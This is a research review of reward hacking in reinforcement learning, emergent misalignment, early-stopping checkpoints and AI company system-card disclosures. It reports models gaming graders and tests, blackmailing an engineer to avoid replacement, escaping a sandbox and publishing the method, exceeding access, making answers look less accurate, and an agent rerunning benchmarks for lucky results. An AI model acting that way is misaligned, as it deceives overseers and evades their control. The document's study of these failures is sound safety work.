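Deng and colleagues also tested how well a few runs predict a recipe's typical onset of hacking. They trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes, split each set of ten runs into two groups of five, and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. Over 100 random splits, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. The error was 8.8% for the recipe that put easy problems first and 44.5% for the one that put the most hackable problems last.

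The error was zero for one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. Most of its runs probably never reached onset, so both medians were the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 26.9%.

Part of the error comes from noise in the five runs being predicted, which are as noisy as the five used to predict them. If the two groups contribute equally, an estimate from five runs is off from the recipe's true median by roughly 23.5%/√2, or about 17%, which is still a large error for a team deciding when to stop.

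Their simulator, SimHack, did better with an average error of 11.3%, although it had seen only ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe. It doesn't simulate the language model itself, only the chance that an answer to each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers sample many answers to every problem from the starting model, 1,024 each for most experiments, and record the share in each category.
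2. At each simulated step, SimHack picks the problems that the recipe schedules and draws a category at random for each answer.
3. It gives each drawn answer a reward and compares that with the other rewards for the same problem, as real training does.
4. It updates the chances for all problems, including those not in the batch. In simplified form, the new chance is proportional to α × old chance + β. The factor α strengthens or weakens an existing tendency, and β introduces a new one, such as a hack that spreads from another problem. Both depend on the answers just drawn.
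5. It repeats this to the end of training and notes the onset, then starts again with new random draws. A hundred repetitions give a distribution of onsets.

To turn a batch of answers into α and β, the researchers use the rules that make the behavior recorded in the ten small runs most likely. Those runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

The 11.3% is probably close to the best possible score on this test, because if two groups of runs differ by 23.5%, no single forecast can be much closer than half that distance to both. SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately than five real runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 with the real order, compared with 0.67.

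Its advantage was much smaller for early onsets of hacking, which a cautious developer would worry about most. Its error score was 7.9% when predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack, compared with 8.3% for five real runs.

### Choosing the recipe that hacks latest

A developer can use such a simulator to choose a recipe before doing any full training runs. Deng and colleagues simulated a range of orders for the same training problems, picked four promising ones and trained real models with them. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. But the ordinary orders included easy problems first and hackable problems first, so the gain over a simple random order may be different.

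The optimizer's curse doesn't affect the 96.6% in the usual way, because the researchers chose the orders in simulation and then measured them in new runs. But they still selected on a detector, since "later" means that the detector labels half the answers as hacks at a later step. If a recipe leads to hacks that the detector misses, its measured onset will also be late.

The detector had little chance of missing a hack in this experiment, because a wrong program could earn the full reward only by passing a test function that the model had written, and the researchers labelled every such program a hack. It can miss more in the runs with printed examples, where a wrong program that passes the examples and at least one hidden test gets the full reward but counts as "other" instead of a hack. If a developer chose an order for its late onset of hacking in that setting, the order might just produce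 more of these programs. The same procedure would be riskier for most developers, because they know less about their loopholes than these researchers did.

### The share of runs that hack

Variation between runs is a main result of Wong and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ten seeds in every condition, and for coding they report the share of the ten runs that end up hacking. A run counts as hacking if its hacks outnumber its correct answers or if the model collapses, meaning its share of correct answers falls below half the starting rate.

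Only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, but the results include them, so collapse can't be used as an easy excuse for dropping runs. Under one especially strong penalty for suspected hacking, 40% of the runs collapsed, and excluding them as broken would have made the penalty look better than it was.

There are three training tasks. The coding task has the same test-function loophole. In the medical task, the model earns full reward for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third task, the model writes short biographies, and the reward counts detail double, so inventing facts can raise it. After training, the researchers measure performance with the loophole closed. In the coding task, this measures how many problems a model that learned to hack can still solve honestly.

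All ten runs without a monitor hacked on the standard coding problems, compared with six of ten on an easier set. Across the experiments, hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems. To check whether the other four runs were just slow to hack, the researchers continued all ten easier-set runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hardly anything changed, which suggests that those four had settled into honest solutions.

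Even ten seeds leave the rate of hacking quite uncertain. Six hacked runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and ten out of ten with any rate above 69%. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as ten against six about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). Other evidence that easier problems help, including the later onset, makes the finding more convincing than these two counts alone do.

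A small experiment that finds no hacking is weak evidence that the recipe rarely hacks. If a recipe hacks in 60% of runs, a team that trains it once has a 40% chance of seeing a clean run. Three clean runs out of three are compatible with a true hacking rate as high as 71%, and ten out of ten are compatible with a rate as high as 31%.

Wong and colleagues mainly studied how to use monitors during training. They also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. In one condition, they removed every answer that met their strict definition of a hack from the updates, but some runs still learned to hack because failed attempts remained in the training data.

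In the biography task, the performance measure can hide the problem because it adds together scores for detail, correctness and quality. The model scored 0.96 before training. Training without the double weight on detail raised this to about 1.4, and training with it raised it to 1.46, although the correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. A team that chose runs by the total would slightly prefer runs whose models make things up. The researchers noticed the problem because they also report the three scores separately.

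### Onsets under a biased judge

The onset of hacking also varies widely between recipes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a language model grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They planted a known bias by adding a bonus of up to 0.5 for one of four superficial features: particular words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed layout. They did this with two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical questions, which made eight settings.

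Hacking took over in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already correlated with good answers early in training, perhaps because ordinary training then reinforced both at once. Hacking never appeared in the other two settings, and Wang and colleagues suspect the model needed longer to discover the bias. They report one run per setting, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

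The measured onset of hacking also depends on the thresholds researchers choose. To mark an onset, Wang and colleagues required both a gap between the biased and unbiased scores and a minimum share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The combinations agreed to within six steps for self-praise on medical questions, but for a single run with the fixed layout, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

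Some benchmarks did not show the damage. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5), so reporting only Arena-Hard would have made the hacked model look better.

### Dropping hacked seeds and cutting runs short

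The next table estimates what would happen if these papers dropped their hacked seeds, which none of them does. Its two right-hand columns are new calculations from the papers' published counts, not results from the papers. They show how many runs would remain if a check caught every hacked run, and the expected share of hacked runs among those remaining if it missed one hacked run in five, as in the earlier example of twenty runs. The *hacktrace* rows cover the ten seeds described earlier and a second set of ten, trained with a strong penalty for cheating.

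| Experiment | Runs that hacked | Runs left after a perfect check | Hacks among survivors if the check misses one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hacktrace*, no penalty | 7 of 10 | 3 | 32% |
| *hacktrace*, strong penalty | 2 of 10 | 8 | 5% |
| Wong and colleagues, standard problems | 10 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Wong and colleagues, easier problems | 6 of 10 | 4 | 23% |

Dropping hacked runs hides the benefit of safety measures as well as the problem they address. With all the seeds included, the penalty in *hacktrace* cuts the hacking rate from 70% to 20%. If a team drops every run that visibly hacked, it sees a rate of 0% with and without the penalty. The team might then choose the recipe without the penalty, particularly if the penalty slightly lowers performance.

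This gets worse if the team also drops collapsed runs. Two of the three survivors without the penalty had collapsed, as had one of the eight with it. Dropping these raises the expected share of hacks among the survivors from 32% to 58% without the penalty, while the share stays at about 5% with the penalty.

A team could also replace each dropped run with a new seed until it had ten runs that did not hack. At the rates in these small samples, that would take about 14 runs with the penalty and about 100 without it. The table would then show ten runs without hacking for each recipe, and readers could see the difference only if the team also reported how many runs it had discarded.

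Cutting runs short can have a similar effect. The next table, also a new calculation, uses the onsets from Wang and colleagues to show how many of their eight settings would have counted as hacked if the runs had stopped earlier.

| Last step of training | Settings past onset |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 8 |
| 100 | 2 of 8 |
| 200 | 3 of 8 |
| 400 | 3 or 4 of 8, depending on the threshold |
| 500 | 6 of 8 |

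Researchers who stopped training at step 60 could truthfully report that a biased judge had caused no hacking in any setting. They could report the same for any recipe, however early the hacking starts, by stopping each run just before its own onset. Under Deng and colleagues' definition of onset, a checkpoint from one step earlier could still hack in almost half of its answers.

Stopping early can also make a method look worse than it is. *hacktrace* compares two monitors that each impose a weak penalty during training. Over the first 120 steps, cheating accounted for 30% of passing solutions with one monitor and 39% with the other. Between steps 260 and 360, the figures were 0% and 51%. The later figures come from six pairs of runs and the earlier ones from sixteen, so the mix of seeds may explain part of the change. But if training had ended at step 120, the paper would have reported two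 similar, rather ineffective monitors and missed that one of them later stopped the cheating completely.

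## Choosing an early checkpoint to avoid emergent misalignment

Ending a run early can hide a harm, as in the examples just given, but it can also prevent one that develops only late in training. Some researchers recommend stopping early to avoid emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained a security flaw and no warning. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and training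 on secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a partial explanation: a model can learn the narrow behavior alone, but general bad behavior is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same examples.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised training on worked examples, so it is only a loose guide to reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a strong effect in models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments, and a less consistent one in a reproduction on open models.

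### Two seeds, two different stories

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested early stopping on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 programming examples, once with insecure code and once with secure code, and then repeated both with a second seed. The original study had relied on eight hand-picked questions, so they wrote 240 unfinished sentences instead, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The measure of harm is

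gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

A run counts as misaligned if this gap is positive and statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both seeds, and three more were misaligned with just the second. A researcher who had used only the first seed would have reported misalignment in 2 of 12 models, compared with 5 of 11 using only the second (one result is missing).

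The seeds may differ less than these counts suggest, because the classification depends partly on how precisely the researchers measured each gap. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as unaffected with the first seed even though its gap was 1.34 points (p = 0.205), while Qwen3-30B-Base counts as misaligned with the second seed with a gap of only 1.00 (p < 0.001). The p-values imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for the DeepSeek gap and at most 0.3 for the Qwen gap.

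A standard error of 1.1 is surprisingly large, because with 720 scores per model on a scale from 0 to 10 it could not exceed 0.27. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge labelled as code, and the figures suggest that this left fewer than 50 usable completions for at least one of the two models. With the second seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 2.29, with a standard error of about 0.9. The gaps for the two seeds therefore differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. This is no evidence that the seeds behaved differently, even though only one counts as misaligned.

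### Stopping before the harm appears

Schreiber and Goldstein then looked for a checkpoint that had learned the task but not the broader misalignment. They saved about eight checkpoints in each run of roughly 40 steps. For each misaligned run, they searched backwards from the last checkpoint until they found one without a significant gap, which they called safe. The next table lists these checkpoints and the result of the same search on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

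| Model and seed | Final gap, in points | Safe step, alignment test | Task learned by then | Safe step, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 3.06 | 8 | 93% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 4.42 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 2.29 | 36 | 99% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 1.02 | 24 | 97% | No significant harm |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 1.21 | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 1.00 | 32 | 100% | No significant harm |
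| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 2.06 | 28 | 87% | 32 |

On average, the safe checkpoints had learned 93% of the task, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining, much as robust overfitting does in image classifiers.

The model here is trained to write insecure code, and a "safe" checkpoint still does so. That may suit a developer who wants insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as producing flawed examples for security training. It is less useful to someone whose training data contained insecure code by accident.

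Betley and colleagues are more skeptical of early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five seeds and tested it every ten steps. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code differed distinguishably in misalignment only after about 40 steps. Their coding behavior diverged earlier but kept improving afterwards, so stopping at that point would lose some task performance. Both studies find that models start learning the task before misalignment appears, but they disagree about how much of the task is left to learn by then. Their step numbers aren't directly comparable, because a step can cover a different number of examples in each study.

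Betley and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to misaligned answers, including answers it would rarely write. In the models trained on insecure code, this probability rose steadily after the first 40 steps. Sampling can miss the start of such a rise. A model that gives a harmful completion once in 500 times on average has a 24% chance of giving none in 720 samples, but it would give about 2,000 in a million completions to users.

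### A safe checkpoint may only be a noisy one

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean either that there is little harm or that the test is too weak to detect it. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the second seed, the standard error at the end of training was about 0.9 points. If it was similar at step 36, any gap below 1.7 points (three quarters of the final gap) would have counted as safe. The step-36 checkpoint could therefore be harmless or almost as misaligned as the final one.

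The backward search makes this worse because it gives a run several chances to pass, as in the earlier example of ten checkpoints per run. If all eight checkpoints are harmful and the test independently has an 80% chance of detecting each one, at least one will look safe 83% of the time. A weaker test labels checkpoints safe more often, so a team that wrote fewer prompts would get a more encouraging result. Schreiber and Goldstein also used the same test results to choose a checkpoint and declare it safe, which favors checkpoints whose measured gap was small by luck.

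The result for DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest case in the study, is unlikely to be luck. The search went back as far as step 8, so every later checkpoint must have had a significant gap. With the first seed, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the task, and then rose steeply. In the runs with safe checkpoints at steps 32 and 36, only the last one or two checkpoints failed the test, so they are much weaker evidence that the harm starts late.

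An experiment with GPT-4o shows how much the "safe" label depends on measurement precision. Because OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of the task performance, and the gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They describe this as removing 76.5% of the misalignment, which counts the remaining 0.56 points as misalignment. But a gap of that size would have counted as safe in Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed, where the standard error was about 0.5.

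Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, show how a small test can make a model appear to learn its training data without becoming misaligned. They trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which the run that had learned the data better also scored as more aligned. The largest alignment advantage for the better-trained run was between 10 and 19 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but between 1.5 and 4 points with 200 to 320 questions. Most of the apparent advantage was noise. Misalignment generally increased as the model fitted the data more closely, although this pattern may differ for models trained on insecure code.

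### Other harms start at other times

TruthfulQA gives a partial check on the chosen checkpoints because Schreiber and Goldstein searched for them using the alignment test, not TruthfulQA. Across all runs, 15 showed significant harm on at least one of the two tests, but only five showed it on both.

A team that used only the alignment test would therefore have missed most of the loss of truthfulness. Of the 12 less truthful runs with results on both tests, seven had no significant gap on the alignment test, so the team would have kept their final checkpoints. In an eighth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the second seed, the team would have kept step 36, although the model had been significantly less truthful at every checkpoint after step 3, by which point it had learned only 6% of the task.

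When Schreiber and Goldstein searched directly on TruthfulQA, they found that 11 of 13 affected runs had a safe checkpoint with over 90% of the task learned. In five of those 11, however, the safe checkpoint was at step 36 or later. A decline detected this late could be a real change at the very end of training or a small, steady loss that became statistically significant only then.

Early stopping failed on the alignment test when the training data contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models ended up with significant harm. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had their last one within the first four steps, when their training loss had fallen by an average of 39% of its total drop, and by 72% at most. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between the training data and the test, which includes questions about human safety. There may be no stage at which a model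 has learned to endanger patients but still passes the test.

TruthfulQA gave a better result on the medical data. Seven models became less truthful, and four of them had a safe checkpoint after at least 90% of the fall in training loss. The paper reports four of six (67%) because it leaves out the model with no safe checkpoint. Including that model lowers the success rate to 57%.

The order in which harms appear may also vary with the data. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study that tested every checkpoint while training a 7-billion-parameter model, found that hallucination rose early in training on medical data, before malicious behavior did. A developer who stopped that training when malicious behavior first appeared would keep a model that already hallucinates more.

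### Prompts that bring the misalignment back

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, could bring out misalignment in the early-stopped versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. They placed a system prompt before each of the 240 unfinished sentences. Some prompts told the model to be evil or malicious, and others mentioned insecure or secure code. The table gives the share of completions that scored 3 or less.

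| Model and system prompt | Trained on secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The paper summarizes these results inconsistently. Its discussion section says early-stopped models have rates comparable to those of models trained on secure code. Its review of related work says this only of DeepSeek-V3.1 and describes early-stopped Qwen3-235B as close to the fully trained model. The data support the second description.

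For Qwen3-235B, the early-stopped model's rate of misaligned completions was at least 16 percentage points higher than the secure-code model's, a gap far larger than chance would explain with 240 completions from each model. Early stopping had mostly kept this model's misalignment from showing up on the ordinary test.

The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 is better but less clear. The 9-point difference between its early-stopped and secure-code versions has a p-value of about 0.05, which is the boundary the study uses to separate safe from harmful. With prompts that mentioned code, the secure-code version did worse, at 60% to 64% against 36% to 45% for the early-stopped version. The secure-code version also gave misaligned completions 22% of the time with no system prompt, so a checkpoint that is no worse than this control can still behave badly.

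Other remedies have also left misalignment that the standard questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The paper didn't test early stopping, but its result suggests an easy extra check for an early checkpoint, which is to repeat the safety test in the format of the training data.

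### What would make a checkpoint safe

A developer could require evidence that the harm is small instead of accepting a lack of evidence that it exists. This means choosing the largest tolerable gap in advance, and accepting a checkpoint only if

measured gap + 1.645 × standard error < largest tolerable gap

If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 720 usable completions per model give a standard error of 0.13 for the gap between two models. A measured gap of 0.2 then passes a limit of 0.5. With a standard error of 0.9, even a measured gap of zero would fail a limit of 1 point. Under this rule, a weak test makes it harder for a checkpoint to pass, so developers have a reason to collect more data. They should also retest the chosen checkpoint with new prompts.

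Signals that are easier to measure can help a team decide when to run the full test. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks how training shifts a model's internal state along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, whereas a monitor based on training loss missed 47%. But it seldom gave advance warning. Of 24 harmful runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. A team using it would therefore need to keep earlier checkpoints to return to. The 6% threshold also means that a model with 5% misaligned answers would count as safe.

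Sudden changes in the trained weights seem to be a less reliable signal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that these changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behavior.

Early stopping works when the harm begins well after the model has learned the task and an adequate test, including prompts that resemble the training data, finds little harm at the chosen checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code comes closest to meeting both conditions. Qwen3-235B passed the ordinary test but not the one with hostile prompts, and the test of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was too imprecise to tell. Even a checkpoint that meets both conditions may not stay safe if someone trains it further on the same data. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a constraint on the model's internal features prevented misalignment during one pass through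 the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

For a model that learns to reward hack, the equivalent of a safe checkpoint would be one that cheats on its tasks but is not misaligned in other ways. Stopping training there might prevent the broader misalignment, but the developer would still have a model that cheats.

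## What AI companies disclose about the models and trials they keep

Companies that release language models decide which runs to continue, which checkpoints to keep and which results to discard. Outsiders learn about these decisions mainly from system cards. Some cards are more than two hundred pages long, but readers still disagree about what it means for a model to pass the tests they describe.

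### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained the company's first broad assessment of misalignment, which built on the Bumpers strategy described earlier. Staff tested checkpoints (which Anthropic calls snapshots) of Opus 4 throughout fine-tuning and changed the training in response to some of the results.

A critic soon objected that this procedure makes passing the tests weak evidence of alignment. If a developer tests many checkpoints, adjusts the training after each failure and releases a model once it passes enough tests, the released model will pass whether or not it is aligned. It might recognize tests and behave well only during them, or it might have learned good behavior only for the situations the tests cover. It might also have passed by luck, in which case it would often fail similar tests that weren't used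 to select it. The critic asked how the card would differ if the model were deceptive, and suggested that Anthropic use some tests rarely, ideally once, when all other work is finished. But the critic acknowledged that a developer whose model fails the last test will go back and fix the model, so that test will also guide training.

Two of the card's co-authors replied that this misdescribed their work. They had relied mostly on people and automated systems that kept searching for new ways to make the model misbehave, so the model had no fixed list of cases to memorize. They had not iterated very hard against the assessment. Their rule was to stop iterating once they were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the release, and if they had used one test heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They also said that the assessment was not a safety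 case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe to release, and that a safety case for Opus 4 would have rested mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

The co-authors also conceded that searching adaptively only delays the problem, because developers can keep retraining until their best search finds nothing. They acknowledged that they had not kept any test completely unused until the end, and agreed that their methods would not catch every problem in future models that can hide their goals.

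Anthropic's Opus 4 card supports the critic on some behaviors and the co-authors on others. Early versions of the model readily helped plan terrorist attacks if instructed to in a system prompt. Anthropic intervened several times, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out, and then judged the problem largely solved. This is the loop the critic described, and a good result after repeated interventions is weaker evidence than the same result on a first attempt.

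Opus 4's blackmail rate is a counterexample, because selection probably didn't make the model look better. In one staged scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The figure would be far lower if Anthropic had kept training until the model passed this test. Anthropic explained that it had tried only general measures, because it didn't understand the cause and considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix.

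In response to the question about deception, the researchers said that they had also tested earlier models and early checkpoints of Opus 4, and that a deceptive model would probably have revealed itself at some point. This is a sensible use of discarded checkpoints, since a model is likely to hide its goals less well early in training. It is less useful for detecting a tendency that appears late in training.

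The critic showed that passing these tests is not enough to establish alignment, and the co-authors agreed. The critic did not show that Anthropic had tuned Opus 4 closely to the tests. The co-authors said they iterated only a little, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check this because nobody published the number of rounds. Even insiders can misremember these details. One co-author wrote that the team had not tried to reduce the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, and later corrected this, saying that there had been some attempt, probably with little effect.

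Anthropic has since begun to measure one of the critic's concerns. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that researchers examined the model's internal state during their main behavioral tests. In about 29% of transcripts, they found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. That figure doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't considered this, but it gives some idea of how many results could be affected.

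### Which checkpoint a score comes from

A system card can mix results from several versions of a model. Four of Anthropic's cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, have the same default but different exceptions.

| Model | Default version for results | Some of the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Final | An outside group tested an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception |
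| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Final | Many dangerous-capability tests use the highest-scoring checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Final | The most severe incidents come from earlier versions |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Final | Tests of AI research ability use an earlier checkpoint |

Using the highest-scoring checkpoint is cautious in a test for dangerous abilities, though it would be misleading in an advertisement. For both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that some checkpoints did better on questions about weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work. Its leadership used an assessment that included every checkpoint's scores. If six checkpoints are equally capable and their scores vary independently, the best is expected to score 1.27 standard deviations above their average. Using the best score therefore makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and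 the company takes more precautions.

For bad behavior, reporting the worst checkpoint would be equally cautious, but companies usually report the final one. That makes sense for users, who only interact with the final model. It is less informative about the training recipe, because a behavior that appears at several checkpoints but not the last may return in the next run.

Test results can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception, tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4 and found that it deceived strategically more than any other leading model the group had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that checkpoint, even internally. Anthropic had seen similar behavior and attributed it largely to the model's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, which it had not yet fixed. Because Anthropic published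 Apollo's assessment, readers know that the training process produced a badly behaved model before it produced the released one.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that it judged the earlier checkpoint used in its AI research tests to be representative of the final model. A few scores from both versions would let readers check this. Even Anthropic evidently finds it hard to keep track of versions. It used another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. According to that review, the draft referred to checkpoints inconsistently and understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response. The review resembles a 2025 suggestion by one of the Opus 4 co-authors that neutral outside experts read the company's internal records, although a company's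 own model is not a neutral outsider.

The word "final" is also ambiguous. It might mean the last step of a schedule the developers fixed in advance, or the point at which they stopped because they liked the test results.

### What happened before the final version

The history of Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic gave a small group 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. One version followed instructions to escape from a closed test computer, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another used a forbidden method to get the answer to a question, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too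 accurate.

The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning of these behaviors. Anthropic's automated audits, run regularly during training, also hadn't made clear how serious the behaviors were, because the audits couldn't imitate long working sessions on networked computers well. The company adjusted the training several times with the incidents in mind, improved the audits somewhat and added new tests. It considers the final version greatly improved and saw no clear case of that version covering up a violation.

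This is a good reason to think that the problem shrank, but it is hard to judge by how much. Clear cover-ups had appeared in fewer than one in a million monitored coding transcripts to begin with. If the true rate had stayed at one in a million, Anthropic would have needed about three million transcripts from the final version for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The same incidents also shaped the later training and tests. This improved the tests, but they are most likely to detect the kind of misbehavior that Anthropic already knew about and trained against.

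Apart from the review of training transcripts, none of Anthropic's alignment tests of Mythos Preview used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the training. This makes it less likely that the model memorized the right behavior for the tests. Selection based on test results was still possible, because staff saw audit results during training and could act on them.

### Trials that drop out of the scores

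Companies also exclude individual test attempts. Anthropic checked every transcript from its tests of Mythos Preview's AI research ability for technical faults, refusals and cheating. It found two kinds of reward hacking that it had not seen before in these tests. Asked to make a training program run faster, the model moved the computation into a function outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup. In a forecasting task, the model found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them.

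Anthropic excluded all trials with such problems from the final scores. This is right for a measure of skill, since the timer in the first example no longer measured the program's speed. But the note on the exclusions gives no count, so readers can't tell how often the model cheated or how many trials failed for innocent reasons, such as a technical fault.

The count matters more for two of the six rows in the results table, which report the best trial instead of an average. For these rows, trials were filtered for exclusions and then chosen by score, as in the earlier example of twenty runs, where checks that caught 80% of hacks still left a 71% chance that the top result was a hack. Anthropic also had people review every trial with a maximum score. If these reviewers caught 80% of the hacks that reached them, independently of the first check, the chance in that example would fall to 21%.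 Reviewing only the top-scoring trials takes little work and gives much of the benefit of a better filter, although reviewers may overlook the same tricks that the automated check missed.

Training produces far more evidence of cheating than these tests do, and Anthropic published some of it. It used an AI system to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training of Mythos Preview. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2% of episodes, it tried to gain more access than the task allowed. These figures are useful because they include behavior that the final model may no longer show. But they are shares of all episodes, so a trick that appears in 0.01% of them could still appear in most episodes of one type of task.

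For Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. It lists editing or deleting tests to pass them among its findings but gives no rate, so readers can't compare how often the two models did this. A review of the final phase can also miss hacks that were common earlier in training.

### When an AI agent chooses the result

A model can now select a favorable run itself. Anthropic describes an internal session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After it finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". In its notes, the model described this as "same code, lucky measurement". It gave a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a single measurement of 7.473 as "NEW BEST".

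The new record's apparent gain of 1.4% came entirely from repeating the measurement. The record was about two standard deviations faster than the median. If measurement times follow a bell curve, roughly 2.3% of them will be at least that fast. The chance of getting at least one time that fast is therefore about 50% with 30 measurements and 97% with 160.

Anthropic picked this one session as an example of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, so it doesn't show how often models do this. The company considered it representative of broader issues that several employees had been working on for months.

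*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on small machine-learning tasks in which the agents themselves kept or discarded experiments. Each agent edited a program, scored it on a public test set, and followed the researchers' rule to keep the change if the score improved and undo it otherwise. The researchers instructed the agents to continue until their time ran out. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test set.

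Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average. Most of the hacking was data leakage rather than selection. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. The judges found hacking in 82.5% of runs on that task.

In the task closest to pure selection, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could expect to beat 50% accuracy on new data. The judges found hacking in only 16.3% of these runs, and they agreed with each other less than on the other tasks, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. Agents often read the public test's labels and used them to compare models, although the instructions forbade it. The judges counted this as hacking only if the submitted solution also exploited the leak or did much better on the public test than on the hidden one.

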